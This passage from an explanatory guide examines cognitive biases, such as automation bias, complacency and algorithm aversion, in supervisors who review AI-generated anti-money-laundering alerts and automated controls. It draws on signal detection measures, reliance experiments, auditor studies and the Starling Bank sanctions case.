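# Cognitive bias training for supervisors who review automated compliance controls and AI-generated red flags

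## What supervisors review and how their errors are counted

Cognitive biases are errors of judgment that lean in a consistent direction, unlike random mistakes. They matter in compliance work because banks, audit firms and financial authorities leave much of the first checking to software, but a person is still responsible for what happens next. The software compares customers with sanctions lists, matches invoices to payments, and flags transactions that may involve fraud or money laundering. Cognitive bias training is meant to help the person reviewing these results notice when the software is wrong, without dismissing it when it is right.

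A supervisor here is anyone answerable for what a firm or an authority does with the output of an automated compliance system. A reviewer decides individual flagged cases. One employee may do both jobs in a small bank, but in a large bank the supervisor mostly checks other people's decisions and opens few cases personally.

### The path of a red flag

A red flag is a sign of possible wrongdoing or misstatement. In a bank, it comes from data such as payments, cash deposits and the customer's stated business. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), distinguishes two kinds of monitoring software. Rule-based systems pick out transactions that fall outside fixed limits. "Intelligent" systems compare an account with its own history or with similar customers, and adapt as data accumulate. Both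 produce alerts, which are red flags queued for review.

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on using language models in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, the reviewer receives each alert with the rule or score that triggered it, the transactions behind it, and the bank's own policies and descriptions of known laundering patterns. The reviewer can explain the alert as benign, keep the account under watch, or escalate it for deeper investigation.

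Some systems also give reasons for their alerts. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a design in which each alert includes the three features that contributed most to the score, the account's deviation from its own previous 30 days, and the results of two separate anomaly detectors. The designers intend this material to go directly into the report to the authorities, so a reviewer may sign a report whose evidence the model selected.

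Other alerts never reach a person. *Research on the Construction of a Human-Machine Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering System* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a system with two thresholds. Software closes alerts below the lower threshold, analysts review those in between, and experts review those above the upper one. The routing score combines the probability of suspicion with the pressure on the queue and the time the case has waited. A case can cross a threshold because the office is busy, so a reviewer who treats the score as a measure of suspicion alone will misread it.

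In a US bank, the investigator then records a conclusion and any recommendation on whether to file a suspicious activity report, and one person or a committee makes the final decision. The FFIEC calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and asks banks to document their reasons. For decisions not to file, however, it now refers examiners to separate guidance from October 2025.

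The share of flags that are correct varies widely between review queues. Gu and colleagues put the share of false alerts from rule-based systems above 95%. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that over 89% of alerts held up for a deployed model that finds money mules (people whose accounts carry criminal funds for others), compared with 61% under the older rules. The base rate, meaning the share of cases under review that are truly problematic, therefore ranges from under 5% to about 90%. Accepting every flag would do little harm in the mule queue but would overload investigators with false alerts in the rule-based queue.

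### When the thing under review is a control

An automated control is a check that software performs without a person, such as screening customers against a sanctions list. Reviewing a control means judging whether the check works, including on cases it did not flag, whereas reviewing an alert means judging whether a particular customer is doing something wrong.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, distinguishes design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control can prevent or detect a material error or fraud when it operates as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it does operate as prescribed. A control can therefore operate effectively even if its design is ineffective. FFIEC gives the example of a filter for structuring, the practice of splitting cash deposits to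 stay under a reporting limit. If the filter flags only daily cash above $10,000, it can operate as prescribed and still miss the deposits just below $10,000 that structuring typically involves.

The standard also ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. An auditor may not infer that a control works from the absence of misstatements in other audit tests. A lack of detected errors is poor evidence, but over-trusting supervisors tend to rely on it.

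Checking less is sometimes legitimate, however. If an automated control has not changed since its last test, and the general controls over programs and access are sound, the PCAOB lets the auditor rely on the earlier result for a time. A control that calculates interest also depends on its rate table, and one that assumes only positive amounts stops working once credits appear in the file. Reduced testing becomes an error of judgment when conditions like these no longer hold and nobody has checked.

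### Who supervises, and what each one sees

The line supervisor in a firm is closest to the case and sees the score, the explanation and the reviewer's notes, usually with a queue waiting. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* assumes, for illustration, 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. At that pace, 1,000 alerts take about 56 shifts, which helps explain why a ready-made recommendation is welcome.

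An auditor later reviews samples, system logs and records of program changes. The auditor is seldom under pressure to clear the queue and can re-perform the control. However, a sample drawn from the alerts contains nothing that the software failed to flag.

The third role is the examiner at a supervisory authority, who judges the firm's process. FFIEC tells examiners to focus on whether the bank generally makes good decisions, and to use individual filing decisions to test this. Its examination procedures add that a bank should not set its number of alerts solely by how many staff it has. Authorities are also acquiring their own models. In *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) see AI's main promise as directing examiners to high-risk activities while people still make the critical decisions. An examiner may then depend on two automated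 systems, the authority's to select the bank and the bank's to select the alerts.

### The errors and their names

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output while giving too little weight to other information. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following incorrect advice from the system, such as escalating a customer whose unusual deposit was a documented inheritance. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

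Complacency means checking an automated system too little before making a decision, given the system's known error rate and the stakes. A complacent supervisor can go months without a visible mistake if the system happens to make none. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine when one would accept the same advice from a person.

Reviewers may ignore flags for reasons other than aversion. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They trace disuse mostly to false alarms, which often arise because designers set the threshold without considering the base rate. A reviewer who has opened hundreds of empty alerts has correctly learned that the queue contains many false alarms, but is wrong to dismiss an alert with strong evidence for that reason. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making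 and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) group over-reliance and neglect together, since a person who oversees a machine may become complacent, over-reliant or "unduly diffident".

The aim is appropriate reliance: following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

These are all faults in the reviewer, but a model can also be biased, for example if it flags customers of one nationality more often than their conduct justifies. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, include both inaccurate and unfair outputs among those that human overseers should detect. The two kinds of bias need separate tests. The model can be tested by comparing its output with known answers, without a reviewer. Giving reviewers the same files with and without the model's recommendation shows how the recommendation affects them.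 Bias training for reviewers will not correct a biased model, and even an impartial reviewer who copies the model's recommendations will pass on its bias.

### One thousand alerts

An invented example shows why the obvious ways of counting errors fail. A bank has 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are truly suspicious. Its model recommends escalating 90% of the suspicious alerts and 20% of the rest. It therefore recommends escalating 235 alerts, of which 45 (19%) are suspicious and 190 are harmless. It recommends closing the other 765, of which five (one in 153) are suspicious.

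Four reviewers now work through the same queue.

| Reviewer | Suspicious cases escalated (of 50) | Harmless cases escalated (of 950) | Accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model | 45 | 190 | 80.5% | 100% |
| Closes everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 76.5% |
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 | 100% | 80.5% |
| Closes 195 of the 235 recommended escalations at random | about 8 | about 32 | about 92.5% | 80.5% |

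The reviewer who closes every alert scores well above the one who copies the model on accuracy, although the first catches no launderers and the second catches 45. The flawless reviewer and the one who closes alerts at random to clear the queue agree with the model equally often, so a manager who watches for "too much agreement" could not tell them apart.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Accuracy combines how well a person can tell two states of the world apart with how much evidence the person demands before saying yes, according to the entry on signal detection theory in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a widely used guide to the arithmetic.

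Two rates go in. The hit rate is the share of suspicious cases that the reviewer escalates, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer escalates. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. Then:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is sensitivity. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell suspicious cases from harmless ones. The second, c, is the criterion, or evidence threshold. A reviewer with a negative c tends to escalate cases, and one with a positive c tends to close them.

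The reviewer who copies the model has 90% hits and 20% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. Suppose that after a training course the same person reaches 95% hits and 31% false alarms. d′ is practically unchanged at 2.14, while c has fallen to −0.57, so the reviewer is now more inclined to judge a case suspicious but no better at telling suspicious cases from harmless ones. In the queue of 1,000, the reviewer would catch two or three more suspicious cases and put about 105 more harmless customers under investigation. A trainer who counted only the suspicious cases caught would wrongly conclude that the course had worked.

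Whether the trade is a bad one depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains how the best threshold depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the relative harms and benefits of the outcomes. For the invented queue, the standard formula implies that the reviewer's original threshold is right if a missed case does as much harm as about 30 needless escalations, and that the threshold after the course is right if a missed case does as much harm as about 65. A bank that has never discussed how these harms compare has no basis for calling either threshold biased.

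*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a reviewer's best policy is to use two thresholds, a lower one where the system has raised an alarm and a higher one where it has not. The example supports this, since harmless cases outnumber suspicious ones by about 4 to 1 among the recommended escalations and by 152 to 1 among the recommended closures. Reviewers are therefore right to rely on the model as far as its record supports, and automation bias is relying on it more than that. The reviewer must also avoid counting evidence twice. If a large cash deposit already raised the score, finding it in the file is not fresh confirmation.

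Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found such a shift in an experiment. They gave 290 people in the UK word puzzles in which they judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some of these groups also got explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group got tools for weighing the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It fell from a strict baseline of 1.16 by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with a recommendation plus explanation. It did not fall significantly in the group that had tools but no recommendation.

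Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, which is reasonable as a point about measurement because accuracy alone would have missed it. It is less clear whether the shift did harm, since the participants began far on the cautious side and the advice moved them towards neutral. Benk and Miller also report that knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not change the criterion, and they conclude that experts are equally susceptible. Their experts were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, so the finding is at most a warning that experienced compliance staff may be susceptible too.

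Changing c and raising d′ require different training. A lecture on how often models miss crime may lower c, and one on the harm done by false alarms may raise it. Either change can be useful if the old threshold did not reflect how harmful misses and false alarms are. Raising d′ is harder because the reviewer has to learn to notice cues in the file that they used to miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the ability to notice relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring, and lists lack of attention, motivation or training among the things that impair it. If a course reports only hits, or only a drop in false alarms, readers cannot tell whether it changed c or d′.

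### Measuring reliance

Signal detection can also measure how well people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). In that paper, a negative c means a tendency to accept advice regardless of its quality. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation to close therefore has a negative c on this scale but a positive c on the scale of suspicion. The paper's model also implies that a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person.

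Other researchers count changes of mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that older measures record only whether the final decision followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Those measures count a shared mistake as over-reliance even when the person made it independently of the AI. In newer studies, participants make a decision, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

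In another invented example, a reviewer starts out wrong on 20 cases where the model is right, and right on 10 where the model is wrong. After seeing the model's advice, the reviewer switches on 15 of the 20 and holds firm on 4 of the 10. Relative AI reliance is 75% and relative self-reliance is 40%. The advice produces a net gain of nine correct decisions, which would count as a success if only accuracy were reported. But the reviewer also gave up six of the ten correct judgments that the model contradicted, and human oversight exists for those cases.

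Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people, so they provide little evidence of how supervisors score on these measures. A live queue also seldom provides the numbers needed to calculate them. Reviewers see the machine's opinion, the alert, before they form their own, so they have no independent first judgment to compare with their final one. Banks also need not establish whether a crime took place, so the true answer often stays unknown. To compute hit and false-alarm rates, a firm needs planted cases, which are test cases with known answers placed among the real ones, and enough of them to give stable rates. The mix of suspicious and harmless cases also matters, because the usual correction for extreme rates can distort d′ when the numbers are unequal. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite, and WISE's *Signal Detection*, a university tutorial,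 gives the conventional correction of replacing 0 with 1/N, where N is the number of cases behind the rate. For the person who closed all 1,000 alerts unread, 50 of them suspicious and 950 harmless, this correction gives a d′ of about 1.0, when the right answer is zero. With equal numbers of each, it gives zero.

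## Agreeing with the system when it is wrong

A reviewer who accepts a bad recommendation has usually accepted many good ones first. In the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, only one in 153 of those the model recommends closing is suspicious. A reviewer who opens 100 of these has about an even chance of finding no error. That reviewer has correctly learned that the model's recommendations to close are usually right, and will probably check the next hundred less carefully.

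### How checking fades

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, gives a formula for how likely an operator is to look at a particular source of information:

chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly the source catches the eye, and effort is how much work it takes to get to it. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks the source is to show something new. Value is the importance of the task the source serves.

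Suppose a customer's account-opening file would show that the customer's stated business is false, but the file sits in a separate archive. Nothing on the alert screen points to the file, and opening it takes effort. A new reviewer opens it anyway, because the chance of finding something and the importance of what it might show justify the effort. After some months of files that agreed with the model, the reviewer no longer expects to find a discrepancy, although the file matters as much as it did before. Then the queue grows, and time spent in the archive leaves less time for the next case. Eventually the reviewer stops checking the archive for alerts that the model recommends closing, and the customer's false statement goes undetected.

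Reviewers can over-rely on a model without believing it is infallible. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a paper on imperfect decision aids, cites research in which people often underestimated how reliable an aid was. It also notes that people often rely on flawed aids to save mental effort for other tasks. A reviewer who complains about the model can still routinely approve its closures, so a questionnaire about trust may not reveal who is over-relying on it.

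Checking somewhat less is reasonable. At 20 minutes an alert, reviewing the recommended closures takes about 51 hours for each suspicious case among them, and a bank might decide to spend that time elsewhere. But complacent reviewers haven't weighed the error rate or the stakes when they stop opening files.

Operators in a laboratory often find out that they missed a failure when the simulated machine hits something. A reviewer who closes an alert about a money launderer may never learn of the mistake. The reviewer then keeps expecting fewer errors from the system, even after a failure that should have made them expect more.

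Researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Automation bias, which others had explained as a bias in decision-making, also depends on similar attentional processes. How much a person over-relies on automation depends on how the person, the situation and the automation interact, and this interaction changes with experience.

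Correcting a reviewer's mistaken beliefs about the model may not be enough to cure over-reliance. If inattention is also a cause, a reviewer who knows the model's exact error rate can still miss the contrary document when busy. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and they conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Their review predates current AI models, and much of the research behind it comes from settings such as aviation, where operators watch a continuous process. Compliance reviewers decide one file at a time, which gives them more opportunity to stop and look.

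### Wrong advice and missing advice

An automated aid can fail by giving bad advice or by giving none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two failures in a simulation where participants had to diagnose what was going on in an environmental control process. A control group worked without an aid. The others had an aid that made no mistakes for several trials, so that they came to depend on it. Then, without warning, it gave either no advice ("automation gone") or incorrect advice ("automation wrong"). Both failures were unexpected, whereas earlier comparisons had mixed up the type of failure with how much people expected it.

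While the aid was correct, participants diagnosed faster and more accurately and had a lower workload. When it stopped giving advice, they took longer and lost some accuracy, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than the loss of advice did.

The closest match to "automation gone" in a bank is an alert that arrives without the usual recommendation. The reviewer still has to decide the case, just as the participants still had to make a diagnosis. The experiment shows that people who know they have a decision to make do better with no advice than with bad advice. A transaction that never triggers an alert is a different problem because no reviewer receives it, so the experiment does not show that omission errors are the smaller risk in compliance work.

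Wickens also argues that a failure does more harm when the automation has taken over more of the work. The lumberjack in his title refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder. In one experiment he describes, people moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. Some steered manually, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice, they completed six trials in which the automation worked perfectly. On the seventh, incorrect coordinates caused the line to lead into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot produced the best results on the routine trials but the worst on the seventh. The guidance line also improved results on the routine trials, and it did little extra harm when it failed.

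A bank faces a similar choice between software that gathers the transactions and marks the unusual ones, and software that also recommends closing the alert. Reviewers who see a recommendation can finish a case without forming their own view of the evidence. Researchers dispute whether the lumberjack pattern holds in complex real settings, so banks should treat it as a design warning rather than a rule that always holds.

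### What it costs to disagree

More recent experiments measure how people handle suggestions they believe come from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. One of its examples is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. This is close to what an auditor does with figures that software has extracted from documents.

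The participants, US residents recruited online, each saw ten tables. Each table came with a suggested figure, labelled as the AI's, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, which let them decide which ones were wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Only the remaining seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to reject it. Half could also win a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%.

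Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions only the errors that participants left uncorrected. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have changed participants' criterion for rejecting a suggestion but left their sensitivity about the same.

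If a bank requires a page of reasons to escalate an alert but only one click to close it, reviewers have an incentive to agree whenever the system recommends closure. Making the form equally long for both decisions would weaken that incentive, though reviewers might then write less on each.

Participants did not become more trusting after three correct suggestions at the start, or more careful after three wrong ones. This fits poorly with the idea that people come to rely on a system because it has a good record. However, three tables are a very short record compared with the hours of practice in the robotic arm experiment or a reviewer's months on the job. Participants did speed up, from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables to 48 seconds on the later ones. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones, so a manager could not have told from average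 times alone whether anyone was noticing the errors.

People's success at correcting errors depended heavily on the type of error. They corrected 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a definition in the instructions. A compliance reviewer may similarly spot a misspelled name but miss a model's misreading of the rules on who counts as a company's owner. Because every participant saw suggestions, the results don't show how much of the problem was over-reliance and how much was the difficulty of the task, since some people would have misread the definitions without any AI.

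The bonus made no meaningful difference, although it was small and most people could not expect to win it. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct ones. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so it does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would make them more accurate. The result also depends on the fact that more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Sceptics would gain much less in a queue where 152 of 153 recommended closures are right.

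### Pathologists and a ten-second limit

Crowdworkers checking emissions tables have little at stake, whereas *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, on a task from their own field. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did so again two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

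The prediction reduced the mean error from 13.55 percentage points to 11.74 without the countdown, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues then checked the estimates against a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA test. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), participants followed the model's mistake from the correct side to the wrong one, compared with 29 in which they moved to the correct side because of its advice. When participants crossed the threshold to agree with the model, they were therefore wrong more often than right, even though their estimates had moved closer to the truth on average. Reviewers also face a threshold when they decide whether to escalate or close an alert. A bank that measured only how close its reviewers' risk ratings came to the right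 ones could miss that the system's advice was causing more wrong decisions than it corrected.

The denominator of the 7% includes images on which the error could not occur, because the participant had started out wrong or the model was right. Relative self-reliance excludes those images, so it would show a higher failure rate. However, no group repeated the task without the model. An estimate close to 25% can fall on the other side of 25% by chance at a second attempt, so the model may not have caused all 38 changes.

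Time pressure did not change how often these errors occurred, with 19 in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.79 percentage points against 19.42. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors worse without making them more common. But they report no significance test for the difference in size, and with 19 cases in each group and a wide spread in both, it could be due to chance. They have stronger evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the predictions. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it in full), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference.

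They also point out that pressure in a clinic comes from the number of cases, not from a clock on the screen. The same is true of a compliance queue, where a reviewer can choose which cases to rush.

### Whether experts are less prone

Much of the research on automation bias tests people who have no reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) groups studies of AI explanations by who took part. Five studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used specialists, but on tasks that did not match their work. Three gave specialists a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias gave specialists tasks that matched their work. The survey suggests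 that much of the bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

This is a fair warning against applying crowdworkers' error rates to bank staff, but the groups are small and differ in more than expertise. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is already on file, and according to the survey, difficulty increases the bias. A small study of specialists can also miss a modest effect.

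The pathologists meet the survey's conditions, and a few of them still gave up correct answers. They worked on one image at a time, so the bias also occurred without a competing task. Their 7% rate is within the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical research. Rosbach and colleagues did not think automation bias was the main influence on the participants, who seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted them. Wickens describes a similar result with 48 people experienced in air traffic control. The aid they used was flawless for several blocks of traffic, then made a recommendation that would have led an aircraft into another's path. Their performance dropped markedly, but the drop was much smaller when they had a display of the aircraft's altitudes.

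Experience seems to reduce reliance. Among the pathology staff, each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a fall of 0.06 on the reliance scale. But the scale measures all movement towards the model's predictions, including correct ones, so the more experienced staff may also have disregarded some correct predictions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the general public, which also suggests that background matters.

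Experts therefore probably make these errors less often than crowdworkers do, but they still make them. The survey's explanation is that online workers do poorly because they want to finish as many tasks as possible, but a professional reviewer whose manager counts closed alerts has the same motive.

### A second signature

Many organisations guard against individual error by adding a second reviewer, as US banks do when deciding whether to report a customer. This protects against a misled first reviewer only to the extent that the second judges the case independently.

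Suppose an analyst catches 60% of the model's wrong closures. If a supervisor independently catches 60% of what remains, only 16% of the wrong closures get through. If the supervisor opens one file in four and signs the rest based on the notes, 34% get through, even though every file has two signatures. The real figure may be higher, because the cases the analyst missed are likely to be the difficult ones.

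The supervisor signing off usually sees the model's recommendation and the analyst's conclusion together, and when the two agree, the file looks settled. In the formula for looking, the analyst's approval lowers the supervisor's expectancy of finding anything new. The analyst may also check less because a supervisor will see the file afterwards. Their agreement with the model can then rest on a single reading of the evidence, possibly the software's. In a related point about data labelling, Beck and colleagues say that agreement between people who saw the same suggestion can overstate the quality of their work.

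Experiments with flight crews suggest that adding a second person does not necessarily solve the problem. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task, using students as participants. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation had not signalled, and just as likely to follow its directives when other instruments contradicted them. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) studied professional pilots and also found that a second crew member did not reduce the errors. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude that automation bias can affect teams.

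The crew experiments are good evidence against assuming that two people are safer than one, but weak evidence of how often a sign-off in a bank fails, because pilots and supervisors work under different conditions. Two pilots watch the same instruments together and can talk to each other. A supervisor reads the file later, often with more time, which should make a separate judgment easier. But the supervisor also sees a colleague's finished conclusion, which the pilots did not have.

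### The sanctions screen at Starling Bank

Over-reliance on a control is harder to see than over-reliance on a recommendation, because the control may produce nothing for a reviewer to disagree with. In January 2023 Starling Bank, a British online bank, found that its automated sanctions control had since 2017 been checking customers against only a fraction of the full financial sanctions list. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, fined Starling just under £29 million in a final notice of September 2024. The fine also covered a separate failing, in which Starling opened accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

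The FCA's case against Starling shows how little a supervisor can learn from the ordinary output of such a control. The case concerned the bank's systems and controls, and it does not establish that anyone there had automation bias. A faulty set-up that nobody tested is enough to explain a gap of this kind.

Genuine matches with a sanctions list are rare in a bank that serves mostly ordinary domestic customers. Suppose a bank would expect one genuine match a year if it screened against the whole list. By chance, it would still have none in about 37% of years. If its software used only a tenth of the list, that would rise to about 90%. A year without a match is therefore unsurprising whether or not the control works. A long-standing fault also causes no sudden fall in alerts for anyone to notice.

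Reviewing the alerts more carefully would not reveal the missing names, because those names generate no alerts. The PCAOB's distinction between design and operation also applies here, because software can run every night exactly as configured even when the configuration is wrong. To find the gap, someone has to compare the list inside the software with the official one, or enter a sample of names from across the official list and see which produce a match.

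## Dismissing red flags that are right

Starling's sanctions control failed without giving reviewers anything to question, whereas rule-based transaction monitoring tends to fail by raising alerts about customers who have done nothing wrong. A reviewer who has closed hundreds of these false alerts expects the next one to be false too, and may close a true one. Experiments with auditors suggest that people also pass over correct red flags when a machine supplied the evidence or a colleague built the test.

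### When most alerts are false

If one alert in 20 is suspicious on average, a reviewer who closes every alert after a glance has a better than one in three chance of finishing a batch of 20 without dismissing a suspicious one.

Closing alerts readily is partly sound judgment, because a reviewer should require stronger evidence before escalating as suspicious cases become rarer. In the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, escalating 90% of the suspicious cases and 20% of the harmless ones was right if a missed case did as much harm as about 30 needless escalations. If the share of alerts that were suspicious fell from 5% to 1%, an equally skilled and careful reviewer who weighed the harms the same way should escalate only about 69% of the suspicious cases and 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would then miss about 31% of the suspicious cases, up from 10%.

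The mistake is to dismiss an alert because most alerts in the queue are harmless, even when its own file contains strong evidence. Suppose again that one alert in 20 is suspicious, and that this file contains an invoice for goods the customer does not trade in. If such invoices are 40 times as common in suspicious cases as in harmless ones, the odds move from 19 to 1 against the alert being suspicious to about 2 to 1 in favour. A reviewer should escalate this alert, but will miss the invoice if they have stopped opening files.

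It can be hard to verify the often-repeated figure, given by Gu and colleagues, that 95% or more of rule-based alerts are false. Banks seldom learn whether a crime took place, so an alert usually counts as false only because a reviewer closed it. If ten of every 200 alerts are suspicious, and reviewers close four of those ten along with all the harmless ones, the bank's records will show 97% false alerts when the true figure is 95%. The wrong closures make suspicious alerts look rarer than they are, which gives the next reviewer a reason to close alerts even faster.

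The figure also varies between rule sets, and even the older rules for finding money mules were right more than half the time. A bank that wants to tell its reviewers how often alerts are wrong should measure the rate in its own queue and have someone re-examine a sample of closed alerts before trusting the result.

In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) gave practising auditors results from a data analytics tool and varied its rate of false positives. The auditors showed little professional scepticism (a questioning attitude to evidence) when that rate was higher. This habit worries compliance departments, but the result does not show that the auditors were wrong. As Barr-Pulliam and colleagues acknowledge, further investigation is less likely to find a misstatement when more of the flags are false, so a sensible auditor would also investigate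 less.

They recommend calibrating the tools to produce fewer false positives. This helps most when the tool gets better at telling suspicious activity from harmless activity. If a bank merely raises the threshold at which a rule fires, it also loses some true alerts, and reviewers never see those cases.

There is less evidence about bank staff. In *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025) attribute decision fatigue among analysts to high false positive rates. They reviewed the literature and proposed a framework but did not test it in an experiment. They also note that few studies explore how anti-money-laundering staff interact with AI.

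### What a fruitless check costs the reviewer

Reviewers have another reason to close alerts quickly if their managers judge them by what each investigation turns up. Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that evaluators rewarded audit staff whose justified scepticism uncovered a misstatement and penalised staff whose equally justified scepticism uncovered nothing. The study replicated a 2016 experiment, and the researchers' attempt to reduce the effect failed.

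These penalties would add up quickly in a compliance queue. Even in the hypothetical queue of 1,000 alerts, about four in five of the alerts the model recommended escalating were harmless, so a reviewer who pursued them all would receive about four penalties for each reward.

The obvious remedy of rewarding people for justified checks that find nothing can backfire, according to research described by NC State (2021). Auditors saw the reward as a better result than they had expected and became averse to risk in later tasks. They grew less sensitive to red flags and less willing to report severe ones to their managers. But auditors whose supervisor consistently rewarded such checks became less averse to risk and more sceptical.

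Barr-Pulliam and colleagues also found that consistent rewards increased scepticism, but not when the false positive rate was higher, which is the condition closest to a bank's rule-based queue. A supervisor can still avoid penalising a reviewer for an escalation that finds nothing by judging it on what the reviewer knew at the time.

### The same evidence from a person and from a machine

Algorithm aversion can lead people to dismiss a red flag even when the system behind it has no record of false alarms. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. Some auditors read that the evidence came from a human specialist at their firm, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The second group proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figure, particularly when the client had used relatively objective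 inputs.

An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment's participants as 170 audit seniors at Big Four firms, with about four years' experience on average. They audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. The audit firm's evidence suggested the allowance was too low and the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The case materials also hinted that management had biased the estimate. For half of the participants, management had valued the property behind the loans by a uniform procedure using market data. For the other half, it had relied on the judgment of loan officers and credit analysts.

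When management had used the uniform procedure, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $19.81 million on the human specialist's evidence and $11.20 million on the AI system's. When management had relied on its staff's judgment, the source of the evidence made no significant difference to the adjustment.

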